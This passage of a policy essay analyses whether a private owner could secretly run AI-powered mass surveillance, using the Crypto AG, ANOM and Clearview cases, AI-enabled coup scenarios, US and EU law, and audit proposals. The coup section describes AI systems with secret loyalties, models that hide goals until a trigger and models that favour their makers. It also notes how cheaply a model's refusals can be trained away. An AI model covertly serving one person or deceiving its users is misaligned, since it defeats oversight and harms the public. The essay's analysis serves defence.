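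The websites that Clearview copied from did little to expose it. Copying billions of photos leaves traces in a website's logs, but the companies either didn't connect those traces with Clearview or kept quiet. Clearview also spread its copying over many sites and several years. Someone trying to collect much more in one year would be easier to notice, and platforms now have better tools for detecting mass copying.

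Security researchers came close to exposing ANOM, since a blogger needed only one phone to see that its connections were suspicious. This kind of check works on devices that people can examine themselves, but not on what a company does inside its own servers.

Payments also left evidence, though most of it was found after people had started looking. BuzzFeed News searched a database of government contracts and found 12 police deals with Clearview. At the Prague fair, the hidden camera recorded First Wap's executives discussing how to keep a sanctioned customer's money out of the company's accounts. A system built by the owner of a company that already runs thousands of servers might leave much less evidence, because the company wouldn't have to buy anything unusual.

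### Acting on secret knowledge can reveal it

A surveillance system has little use until somebody acts on what it finds, and each action gives other people a reason to ask how the operator knew. In 1927, British ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow, and the Soviet Union then switched to ciphers that Britain could not read.

Crypto AG was nearly exposed in the same way. After a bomb killed two American soldiers and a Turkish woman in a West Berlin nightclub in 1986, President Reagan announced that the United States had precise evidence that Libya had ordered the attack. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto AG's machines and began to worry that its own were compromised. In 1992, it arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman.

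A simple rule describes the dilemma. Let v be the gain from acting on one piece of information, q the chance that the action exposes the system, and V the value of having the system stay secret. If exposure would destroy that value, acting is worthwhile only when

$$v>qV$$

Suppose that secrecy is worth $1 billion to the owner and that each action based on the system's information carries a 1 percent risk of exposure. The owner should then act only when the gain exceeds $10 million. This threshold rises with the value of the system, so a careful owner can use a more valuable system less freely. The risk also adds up, and after 100 such actions the chance that the system is still secret is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 percent.

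Operators can lower q by acting on what they learn only when other people can think of an innocent explanation for how they knew. During the Second World War, the Allies often sent a plane to "discover" an enemy convoy they already knew about from decrypted messages. Police who learned of drug shipments through ANOM also had to conceal their source from the smugglers. Some uses carry little risk even without such precautions. Catsimatidis could identify his daughter's companion without exposing Clearview, and First Wap's targets had no reason to connect a misfortune with a phone search. Billionaires have many advisers and contacts, so a few good guesses about a rival's plans would not look strange.

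Repeated use is riskier because it creates a pattern. If the owner of a social network kept learning what its users discussed in private messages, those users might compare notes. They could also set a trap by sending each other a false story and seeing whether the owner acted on it. AI increases this risk for an impatient owner, since a system that can answer a million questions a day creates many more temptations to act.

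### The systems nobody has found

These five cases, like the three that Grimes used, do not include any system that is still secret. The same list made in 1990 would have left out Crypto AG, which had already been secretly owned for 20 years.

Looking only at exposed systems makes secrets seem shorter-lived than they are. Suppose, as an invented example, that secret systems face a constant risk of exposure and stay secret for 50 years on average. Only about a third of those that began 20 years ago would be public by now, and those would have stayed secret for about nine years on average. A historian who studied only the exposed systems would therefore estimate an average of about nine years instead of 50.

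This list of systems that worked is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out attempts that failed quietly and projects that reporters or employees exposed before completion, such as Google's Dragonfly. All five operations here stayed secret for more than two years, but they are famous partly because they lasted long enough to do something, so a new one might not stay secret that long.

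The cases show that a small private team can keep a surveillance system out of the news for two years, even while selling it to hundreds of customers. They give much less reason to think such a system could become global in that time. ANOM took more than two and a half years to grow from 50 phones to 12,000. Clearview collected billions of photos in about three years, but the photos were public, and it couldn't read anyone's messages. The systems the NSA and GCHQ had in 2013 are still the closest to universal, and those agencies had legal backing.

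AI would speed up some of this work, particularly the programming and analysis. It would also speed up investigations, which can be slow relative to a two-year project. Martinez's request led to a newspaper story in six and a half months, but Lighthouse Reports and its partners took about a year and a half to publish their findings from the First Wap archive. At that pace, reporters who found a similar archive six months into a two-year project would publish just as the project was finishing.

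## What one person could do with such a system

Many people fear that someone who could read everyone's messages would gain power that nobody could take away. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Knowing what other people say in private gives the owner leverage over them.
2. Using that leverage widely used to take many helpers, some of whom would refuse. AI can do the helpers' work.
3. A private owner doesn't face elections, and courts and inspectors can't examine a system they don't know about.
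4. One person could therefore gain lasting power over everybody else.

### How well the leverage works

Blackmail has worked best for people who already held official power. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, partly because politicians feared the files he kept on them. In Peru in the 1990s, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and filmed many of them taking the money so that they couldn't turn on him. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found from his records that a typical bribe to a television owner was about a hundred times larger than one to a politician. But Montesinos never bribed Canal N, a small cable channel, and in September 2000 it showed a film of him bribing a congressman. By the end of November, President Alberto Fujimori was out of office.

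Victims can also refuse to give in. In 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King recordings from bugged hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. King carried on, and reporters didn't publish the material when the FBI offered it to them. AI would make secrets easier to find, but threats would be no safer for the blackmailer, because each victim would learn that somebody has their messages.

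Trading on stolen information is more discreet. The economist Kenneth Ahern found that traders in American insider-trading cases earned an average of 35 percent in about three weeks, though those who escaped prosecution may have made smaller profits. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers stole more than 100,000 unpublished company announcements from newswire firms, and traders made over $100 million from them, according to US regulators. Profits on that scale would not pay for a universal system, whose analysis alone might cost $1.7 billion a year, but they would easily pay for a social network owner to read users' direct messages. A billionaire could bet far more than those traders did, but large purchases push up the price, US rules require big shareholders to disclose their stakes, and regulators look for people who keep buying just before good news.

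Knowing an opponent's plans in advance can be worth even more. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921, Japan asked for a battleship tonnage limit equal to 70 percent of America's. American codebreakers had read a telegram allowing Japan's negotiators to accept 60 percent if they had to, so the Americans held out for 60 percent and got it.

Companies have used private data in a similar way. In 2013 Facebook bought Onavo, whose app sent a phone's internet traffic through Onavo's servers. Internal documents published by the British Parliament show that Facebook used the app's data to track WhatsApp's growth, which did not require reading messages. Facebook then agreed to buy WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014.

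Such searches can also fail. In 2022, employees of ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used data from journalists' TikTok accounts to check whether the journalists had been near ByteDance staff who might be leaking. They didn't find the leakers, and ByteDance had to admit what they had done.

The evidence for tailored persuasion is weaker. In experiments published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had AI models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The conversations often changed opinions by several percentage points, but tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one point on average. Francesco Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect in short online debates. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political party, it was the more persuasive side in 64 percent of the debates with a clear winner. Neither group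 tested a model that had been given years of somebody's private messages, which could reveal far more.

Persuading a few powerful people might take less effort than persuading a country. In *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines an AI campaign that targets each member of the US Congress individually with offers of money and help with re-election. Hadshar acknowledges that nobody knows how well these techniques would work.

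### Doing without helpers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 staff and at least 170,000 informers in a country of 16 million people. They knew a great deal about the opposition, but on 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig and the security forces did not shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. The Stasi's files were of little use to a government whose forces would not or could not act on them.

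AI could replace most of the people who gather and read such files, which would leave fewer people to refuse. Suppose each person who receives an immoral order has a 1 percent chance of refusing it. If the plan needs 500 people, the chance that they all obey is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7 percent. If it needs ten, the chance is about 90 percent. One refusal may not stop a plan, because the leader can find somebody else, but many refusals usually do.

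Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, develops this idea in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The paper examines how one person or a small group could use AI to seize control of a country, including an established democracy, and identifies three dangers.

One possibility is an AI workforce that obeys a single leader. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, and have to give them some reason to cooperate. A president who replaced these people with obedient AI systems would no longer need their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues worry most about robots and drones that could fully replace soldiers, because the head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces and could argue that the machines should follow presidential orders.

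Another danger is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to work for its users but covertly serves one person. The head of an AI company could order existing AI systems to build this loyalty into the next generation, which could then pass it on to later ones. Eventually an army might buy systems that secretly answered to the company's head. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until a certain signal appears, though as of April 2025 the deception was basic and easy to discover. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) reports that some commercial AI systems play down controversies about the companies that made them. This bias is much milder than helping with a coup, and could arise without anybody intending it.

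The remaining danger is that only a few people could have access to AI far better than everyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, leaving their opponents with no equivalent defence. Company heads could demand unrestricted access for themselves while limiting everyone else's for safety reasons.

A plotter might not need most of the army. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson cites the political scientist Naunihal Singh's argument that soldiers mainly want to avoid being on the losing side. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement can become true. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10 percent of a country's military AI obeyed the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis.

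A surveillance system could help its owner plan a military coup. An owner who read officers' messages would know who was unhappy, who trusted whom and what each officer expected the others to do. The owner would still need people to carry out the coup, for example by seizing the radio station.

### Why an outside billionaire is an unlikely plotter

Davidson and colleagues think the people most likely to stage such a coup are heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials. A billionaire outside those groups has no chain of command to automate and no advanced AI to monopolise. Anyone who tried to build a private army today would need many people and a lot of time, so the authorities would notice and stop it. Davidson and colleagues think this could change if AI could design and manufacture weapons without human help, but that would take AI much more capable than a surveillance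 system needs.

Even the head of an AI company would face serious obstacles. Davidson says a new test on a stored copy of the model could reveal a secret loyalty years later. Training records might also reveal it, and the company's own staff might look for it. Armies use many specialised systems, so a loyal chatbot would not automatically control their drones. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, adds that a leader who had taught an AI to hide its loyalties might reasonably fear that it was also hiding loyalties of its own. Davidson thinks this would deter only companies that were already worried about losing control of their AI.

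In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the blogger nonplus (2026) estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of this risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These numbers are based largely on gut feeling, but the reasoning about governments applies even more strongly to a billionaire with less advanced AI.

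### What new hacking abilities change

In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a small group hacks a country's autonomous weapons, disables some of them and uses the rest to seize power. This seemed unlikely when their report came out in April 2025. A year later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, the model that had found thousands of serious software flaws. Some AI governance researchers then argued that coups had become easier because plotters would need fewer skilled hackers. Plotters might not need to capture weapons if they could disrupt communications or power at the right moment in a political crisis.

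Most people in this debate thought Anthropic was right to give selected companies early access to Mythos so they could defend against such attacks. But this meant a private company was deciding who could protect themselves first, and no public body had set the criteria.

Better hacking tools make sabotage by a small team more plausible. They don't make the full scenario possible yet, because no country has replaced its soldiers with fully autonomous weapons that a hacker could turn against it. Exclusive access to these abilities has also been brief so far, because several companies have developed them within months of each other.

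### Whether anyone could stop the owner

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not prove that people will permanently lose control. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss of control also has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail.

Secrecy best explains how the owner of a private surveillance system could escape accountability. Courts can order private companies to hand over records and regulators can fine them, but only if they know there is something to investigate. The NSA's systems were secret too, but the agency had an inspector general, and a billionaire's secret system would not. In 2013 the inspector general reported that NSA staff had deliberately misused the agency's tools in 12 known cases over about ten years, often to spy on partners or former partners.

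Once a government knows about a private surveillance system, it can usually shut it down. The information the system collects would not give its owner the force to resist, and very rich people have lost to states before. In 2003 Russia arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then its richest man, and later broke up his oil company. In August 2024 a Brazilian judge blocked X after Musk refused to obey court orders, and also froze Starlink's Brazilian bank accounts. X complied and was back online in less than six weeks. An owner who could read the judge's messages would have learned about the order earlier, but would still have had to obey it or lose the Brazilian market.

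Rivals may have similar tools. Intelligence agencies already intercept messages, other platform owners can analyse their own users' data, and anyone can download a capable open-weight model. Hadshar acknowledges in 80,000 Hours that power might stay distributed for reasons like these. People who are powerful now will fight hard to keep their position, provided they can tell that somebody is taking it.

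Institutions also take time to change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how quickly this happens. They see existing institutions as a source of stability, but think they need serious reform. Kapoor and Narayanan set out much of this view earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. If they are right, somebody could learn a government's secrets within two years but would find it much harder to replace its officials, judges and police with machines.

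In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi describe AI as a way of reorganising relations between people, like a market or a bureaucracy. They don't expect even human-level AI to produce a bureaucracy without humans. If they are right, the owner of a surveillance system would still depend on other people, though perhaps on different ones.

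But slow institutions are also slow to respond to abuse. European regulators took two years after Clearview's exposure to start imposing large fines, and the company is still operating. If AI improves very quickly, the people who are supposed to restrain its owners may not understand what is happening until it is too late, as Hadshar argues.

Surveillance also weakens the people who would normally organise resistance. Journalists, opposition politicians and prosecutors have to plan before they act, and they do much of that planning in messages. Clearview's staff discovered Hill's investigation just from police officers' searches for her face. An owner who could read her messages might have known what she had found, who her sources were and when she planned to publish. With that warning, an owner could destroy records, hire away a witness or start a legal fight early, without threatening anybody.

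Power can also become concentrated without a coup. Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar in December 2025, reports that Hadshar thinks gradual changes may be as dangerous as deliberate power grabs. In one scenario from the 80,000 Hours interview, elections continue and most people get richer, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and shape what everyone else believes. There might be no single event that would make courts or voters react.

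The claim that the power would last is the hardest part of the argument to defend. Hadshar argues that an AI-backed regime could be nearly permanent because strikes don't work if machines do all the jobs, uprisings fail against automated armies, and an AI government could follow a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death. A system that reads messages provides none of that automation. Its owner would also have the same problem as Crypto AG's owners, since using the information often makes exposure more likely. The more realistic danger is something like Hoover's career, with one person quietly manipulating politics or business for years. That would be a serious abuse of power, but far less than control over everybody.

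### Similar power without the secrecy

A billionaire can gain much of this influence openly. A platform's owner can analyse what users write and also control what they see. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook showed a message about voting to about 60 million users, and many of them also saw which friends had voted. Robert Bond and colleagues estimated that the message led about 340,000 more people to vote. The message didn't favour a party, but an owner could help one by showing a similar message only in certain places.

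Donations are another legal route, although an unreliable one. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US elections, and Trump, whom he supported, won. The following spring, Musk and groups linked to him spent around $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court race, and their candidate lost by about ten percentage points.

Selling surveillance technology to governments brings money and influence, and sometimes access to data. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of the software company Oracle, has publicly argued for AI monitoring. In September 2024, according to 404 Media, he described to financial analysts a system in which police body cameras, car cameras and drones would stream constantly to Oracle's data centres, where AI would watch the footage. He predicted that "citizens will be on their best behavior" as a result. *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* (Hetzner,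 2024) points out that Oracle would have a growing business in analysing this data for the authorities.

Ellison also presented the idea as a way to hold police accountable. AI would supervise every officer and report problems to the appropriate person, according to Fortune (2025). Many police reformers have supported body cameras for the same reason, though not necessarily with AI monitoring the footage.

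At a conference in Dubai in February 2025, Ellison urged governments to combine their scattered records on citizens so that AI could use them. eWeek's *Ellison Thinks US Should Let Oracle AI Study All National Data* reports that this would include genomic data. Ellison argued that it would improve services and health, save money and reduce fraud, as Fortune also reported. Critics replied that a single database could be the first step towards surveillance of everyone in the United States, according to eWeek, and Gizmodo likened Ellison to a science fiction film villain. Both sides have a point, because a database that gives doctors access to all of a patient's records can also be used by an official with a grudge against that patient.

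The open surveillance Ellison describes is in one way more powerful than a secret system, because people change their behavior only if they know somebody may be watching. Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent after the Snowden revelations. The targets of a covert system carry on as before, which makes their messages more useful to the owner but gives the owner no control over how they behave.

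Oracle also shows how one company can combine several sources of influence. In 2025 it signed a $300 billion deal with OpenAI and was expected to oversee the algorithm and security of TikTok's American business, according to Ma (2025). Neither arrangement was secret, and the TikTok plan had the government's support. Zuckerman warns in *AI's railroad to corruption* that concentrating so much power in the largest AI infrastructure companies could revive the corrupt politics of America's Gilded Age, when railway owners had enormous influence over politicians.

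A government post can give someone access to data that no broker sells. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Musk led in practice while holding a temporary government post. Trump ordered agencies to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records, as far as the law allowed. The administration argued that DOGE staff needed the data to find fraud and replace outdated computer systems. Unions, states and privacy groups sued, arguing that the Privacy Act of 1974 forbade such broad access.

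In February 2025, a federal judge temporarily kept DOGE staff out of the Treasury's payment systems, and in March another judge restricted their access to Social Security records. In June the Supreme Court let them use those records while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. In August the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, Charles Borges, alleged that DOGE staff had copied records on more than 300 million people to a poorly protected cloud server. The agency replied that the data was secure. In January 2026 the Justice Department told a court that DOGE staff had shared some Social Security data through an outside server that the Social Security Administration had not approved.

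A presidential order gave DOGE's staff access within weeks to records of Americans' earnings, benefits and payments. A billionaire without public office could get these records only by hacking or bribery. Musk held a public post at the time, so the case doesn't show what a private person could do alone, and no public evidence shows that he took the records for private use.

Compared with a covert project, these routes offer legal authority and large staffs with no secret to keep. But they leave records that journalists can request and judges can examine, as happened with DOGE. They also depend on the government's goodwill, which can disappear quickly. Musk left DOGE at the end of May 2025, and within a week Trump publicly suggested cancelling the government's contracts with Musk's companies.

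## Laws and safeguards

In most of the world, it is a crime for a private person to secretly intercept other people's messages, but much of an open-data system would be legal in the United States. The legality of an owner's system falls between the two.

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Buy phone locations | Legal in most states | Rarely legal without consent |
| Copy public posts | Usually no crime, but may breach a site's terms | Needs a legal ground and usually notice to the people concerned |
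| Build a face database from scraped photos | No federal ban; Illinois requires consent | Banned |
| Secretly analyse stored messages on one's own service | Unclear | Illegal |
| Tap networks or hack phones | Crime | Crime |

### Buying and scraping data

The United States has no general federal privacy law. *The State of Privacy* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, compares the 21 broad state privacy laws. Some states have begun to ban sales of location data even when the phone's owner has agreed. *Data Brokers Face Rising Regulatory Pressure From States* lists Maryland, Oregon, Virginia and Connecticut, and Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) reports that New Jersey has banned sales of sensitive data, including precise locations, since 30 June. These five states have about 32 million people, a little under a tenth of the US population. The bans apply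 to sellers and protect only each state's own residents, so a buyer could still get data on everyone else.

The US consumer finance regulator proposed a stricter federal rule that would have treated many data brokers like credit-reporting agencies, which may sell a person's file only for certain purposes, such as lending. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025, according to NCLC's *What States Can Do* (2026).

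The strictest federal limit on bulk data concerns foreign buyers, so an American billionaire could buy Americans' location, health, financial, genetic and biometric data without breaking it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Security* describes the programme, which has worked like an export control on these data since April 2025. It restricts deals with "countries of concern", which include China, Iran and Russia, and with people or companies under their control. Criminal penalties reach 20 years in prison, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Implements Bulk Personal Data Transfer Restrictions*.

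Copying public posts is mostly a matter for civil courts. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that the company hiQ had probably not broken the main US anti-hacking law by copying public LinkedIn profiles, but LinkedIn later won its claim that hiQ had breached its terms.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal justification for nearly all of this surveillance. It applies to anyone who monitors the behaviour of people in the EU, even from abroad. An operator who gets data from a broker or website must normally tell the people concerned within a month, which a secret project can't do. A billionaire with no customers might try to use the law's exemption for "purely personal" activity, but this would probably fail. In 2014 the EU's highest court refused the exemption to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street.

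The EU AI Act adds a ban on one kind of scraping. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if four conditions are met: somebody sells, puts into service or uses an AI system; the system creates or expands a face-recognition database; it does so by untargeted scraping, collecting as much as possible without looking for particular people; and the images come from the internet or CCTV. A database counts if it can be used to recognise faces, even if it has other purposes. The ban doesn't cover scraping voices or scraping faces without AI, though the GDPR still applies to both. AlgorithmWatch (2025) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for companies, 7 percent of annual turnover. For someone with $50 billion, €35 million is less than a thousandth of their fortune, and Europe has struggled to enforce its fines against Clearview.

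An open-data system built in the United States could be mostly legal in its coverage of Americans if it avoided stolen databases. A global system would also have to profile Europeans, which would break European law. China requires a security review before a company exports personal data on more than a million people.

### Reading messages

The US Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept a call or message, to have someone else intercept it, or to knowingly use the contents afterwards. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, according to the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023). The Act also covers the unencrypted satellite links described earlier, because its exception for unscrambled satellite broadcasts does not apply to telephone calls or data.

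The law is less clear when the company carrying the messages reads them. Under the Wiretap Act, its staff may intercept messages only when necessary to provide the service or protect the company's rights and property. Phone companies may listen to calls at random only to check quality. A separate part of the U.S. Code protects stored messages, but its ban on unauthorised access does not apply to conduct that the service provider authorises. A platform's owner could argue that the company had authorised its own system to read its database.

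That argument might fail. If the files went to the owner personally or to another of the owner's companies, a court might treat this as illegal disclosure. Consent from one party to a conversation can make interception legal, but not if the purpose is a crime such as blackmail. Courts have also been sceptical of consent buried in privacy policies. In 2013 a federal judge allowed a lawsuit over Google's scanning of Gmail for advertising to proceed, because she was not convinced that users had agreed to the scanning or that it was part of running an email service. The FTC can also take action against a company that misleads its users. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 after it targeted adverts using phone numbers that people had provided for account security.

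Metadata has weaker protection than the content of messages. EFF's *Privacy* notes that US law generally lets providers give non-content records to private parties, though not to the government. A platform could therefore more easily justify mapping who contacts whom than summarizing what they wrote.

In the EU, an owner's system would break the GDPR and the rules on confidential communications. Some national laws also provide for prison sentences. In Germany, an owner or employee of a telecoms company who unlawfully passes on what customers communicate can be imprisoned for up to five years.

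A universal system would be illegal almost everywhere. CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026) counts 82 parties to the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, which requires members to outlaw unauthorized access to computers. The United Nations has since drawn up its own convention, which also lists illegal interception. Enforcement is less consistent, and at the end of 2025 only 54 percent of states broadly had specific powers to secure electronic evidence, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*. Police without those powers may struggle to investigate servers in another country.

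### What the owner has to disclose

Most disclosure rules concern money, buildings and the training of AI models. Besides notices of share sales, anyone who buys more than 5 percent of a listed US company and might seek to influence it must report the stake within five business days and state why they bought it. Private companies disclose much less. In March 2025 the US Treasury stopped requiring American companies to report their real owners to a federal register. That register was never open to the public.

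Large data centres leave records such as permits and grid applications, as Colossus did. The EU also requires operators of most data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report energy and water use every year. A system that read all of WhatsApp's text would exceed that threshold, but its operator wouldn't have to report what the computers were for.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require more detailed disclosures, but only from companies that develop the most powerful models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier developer as someone who uses more than $10^{26}$ calculations to train a model. Such a developer must publish a report before making a new model available to others. One with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks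 from using its models internally.

The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same thresholds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes two differences from California's law. Privately held large developers must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of them, or did in the past five years. They must also report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

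Running an existing model for surveillance triggers none of these duties. A universal system's 30,000 H100s, working at about 40 percent of peak speed, would perform $10^{26}$ calculations in three to four months, but the laws count only those used for training. Retraining a downloaded model so that it stops refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that amount. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the RAISE Act doesn't create a separate regulated class for those who merely use AI.

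An owner who also controlled a frontier developer would have to file the reports, but could probably leave the surveillance out of them. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model that helps make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or escapes control. A model that summarises private messages for its owner does none of these. A model that hacked phones on its own might count as a catastrophic risk if the damage was large enough.

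Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, with a deadline of January 2028, according to Venable. But a draft federal bill would override state AI laws, while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The EU has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Those duties cover uses such as hiring, lending and policing, so even after that date many of them would not apply to a billionaire's private files.

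### Checks by AI and cloud companies

AI companies' own rules are stricter than the law in this respect. Anthropic's usage policy forbids tracking people's location or communications without their consent, and OpenAI's bans face-recognition databases built without consent.

OpenAI has closed accounts for breaking such rules. In February 2025 it reported banning a group of users, probably in China, who had used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. The tool was meant to find posts about anti-China protests in Western countries and report them to Chinese security services. It apparently ran on a version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, so OpenAI couldn't switch it off. OpenAI found the users only because they had used ChatGPT for help with the programming. That October, OpenAI reported banning another user who had asked for help with a proposal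 to compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records.

Somebody who runs a downloaded model on their own computers avoids these checks completely, even if the model's licence forbids illegal surveillance.

Cloud companies check who their customers are and whether they can pay, but they usually promise not to look at customers' data. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud since 2022. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the company knew this customer well, but it acted only in response to the report. It reviewed its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and cut off some of the unit's services in September.

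In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train powerful models. Neither requirement would cover an American who rented chips to run an existing model.

### Cutting off the data

A national ban on selling precise location data would damage an open-data system more than any other proposal, because no other data legally for sale shows as much about where people go. Advertising and data companies "staunchly opposed" the bans in Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority*. Free apps earn money from targeted adverts, so a ban would force some to charge users or close. ITIF considers the current mix of state laws unworkable in the long term and wants a single federal standard.

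A ban would also need to define a sale carefully. Alabama's new privacy law, which takes effect in May 2027, generally doesn't count transfers of data for analytics as sales, according to Venable. A ban on sales also wouldn't prevent a billionaire from buying an app company and collecting the locations directly.

Wider use of end-to-end encryption would limit an owner's surveillance system more than any other safeguard. If a social network encrypted its direct messages, its owner could read only metadata and public posts, unless the company secretly changed the app. Police and child-protection groups object that such encryption also hides evidence of serious crimes and stops companies from scanning messages for images of child abuse. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud backups from British users after the government, acting on such concerns, secretly ordered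 it to provide access.

Encryption also makes some popular features harder to offer. People want to search years of messages on a new phone, and increasingly want an AI assistant to read them. Chatbots are the hardest to offer with encryption, because most models run on the company's servers and need readable text.

### Encouraging insiders to speak

Whistleblower protection matters most for an owner's system, where about ten people might know the purpose and outsiders can see very little. If better protection doubled each person's chance of leaking from 1 to 2 percent a year, the chance of exposure within two years would rise from 18 to 33 percent.

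Existing AI laws might not help these employees. SB 53 protects people who tell regulators or their employer about dangers from a catastrophic risk or violations of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Secret surveillance is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an employee would probably have to rely on California's general protection for people who report crimes to the authorities. Neither law clearly protects someone who goes to a newspaper, although reporters exposed both Clearview and First Wap.

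Employers worry that stronger whistleblower protection would encourage false accusations and leaks of trade secrets. Reporting surveillance can also expose its victims a second time, because the best proof is a sample of their stolen messages. A law could address this by letting employees show the evidence to a judge or regulator first.

### Tracking chips and auditing models

IFP recommends that the US government track who buys American AI chips, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other countries' cooperation. Both proposals mainly target foreign AI programmes. Sales records could show that several front companies were buying chips for the same person, which would make a secret data centre harder to build. The records would help little against a known AI company that bought 30,000 chips openly, and not at all against an owner's system that needed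 46 chips. Chip buyers would also have to trust the government with information about their business plans.

In its paper on AI-enabled coups, Forethought proposes auditing AI systems for secret loyalties by examining the models, their training data and the code used to train them. Forethought concedes that such loyalties could be very hard to detect, particularly if the developer is technically far ahead of the auditors, and that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. A surveillance system poses a more basic problem for auditors because its model may have no hidden loyalty to find. An ordinary model instructed to summarise messages would pass the audit, because the wrongdoing lies in who gave the instruction and where the messages came from. Forethought also recommends that companies share information about how they use their computing power, which addresses this problem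 more directly.

### When the safeguard is surveillance too

An inspector can't find out whether a data centre is reading private messages without learning something about the data inside. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings of chips' physical activity to identify AI training, with 98.2 percent accuracy across all their tests and 43 to 87 percent in the hardest disguised cases. Their method protects privacy because it never examines the content, but like the power readings described earlier, it couldn't show whose messages a model was processing.

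A government agency whose inspectors could read the content held by every messaging service and data centre would have much of what a universal surveillance system needs, plus the legal authority that a billionaire lacks. The agencies best equipped to carry out such inspections include the NSA, and the public learned about its bulk collection only from a leak. IFP lists avoiding "a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused" among its criteria for AI policy. This objection is strong enough to rule out routine inspection of content, because it would create a larger surveillance system than the one it was meant to prevent.

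A narrower check could examine who reads the messages. Large companies already log which employees and programs open a database. Without reading any messages, an outside auditor could search these logs for a program that copies every direct message to machines with no known purpose. The EU may be able to do something similar. Orrick reports that this year's changes made the EU's AI Office the sole supervisor under the AI Act of AI systems built into very large online platforms, and clarified its powers to inspect them remotely and on site. Such an audit could fail, however, because the platform's own engineers maintain the logs, and the few who knew about the surveillance could leave their program out of them.
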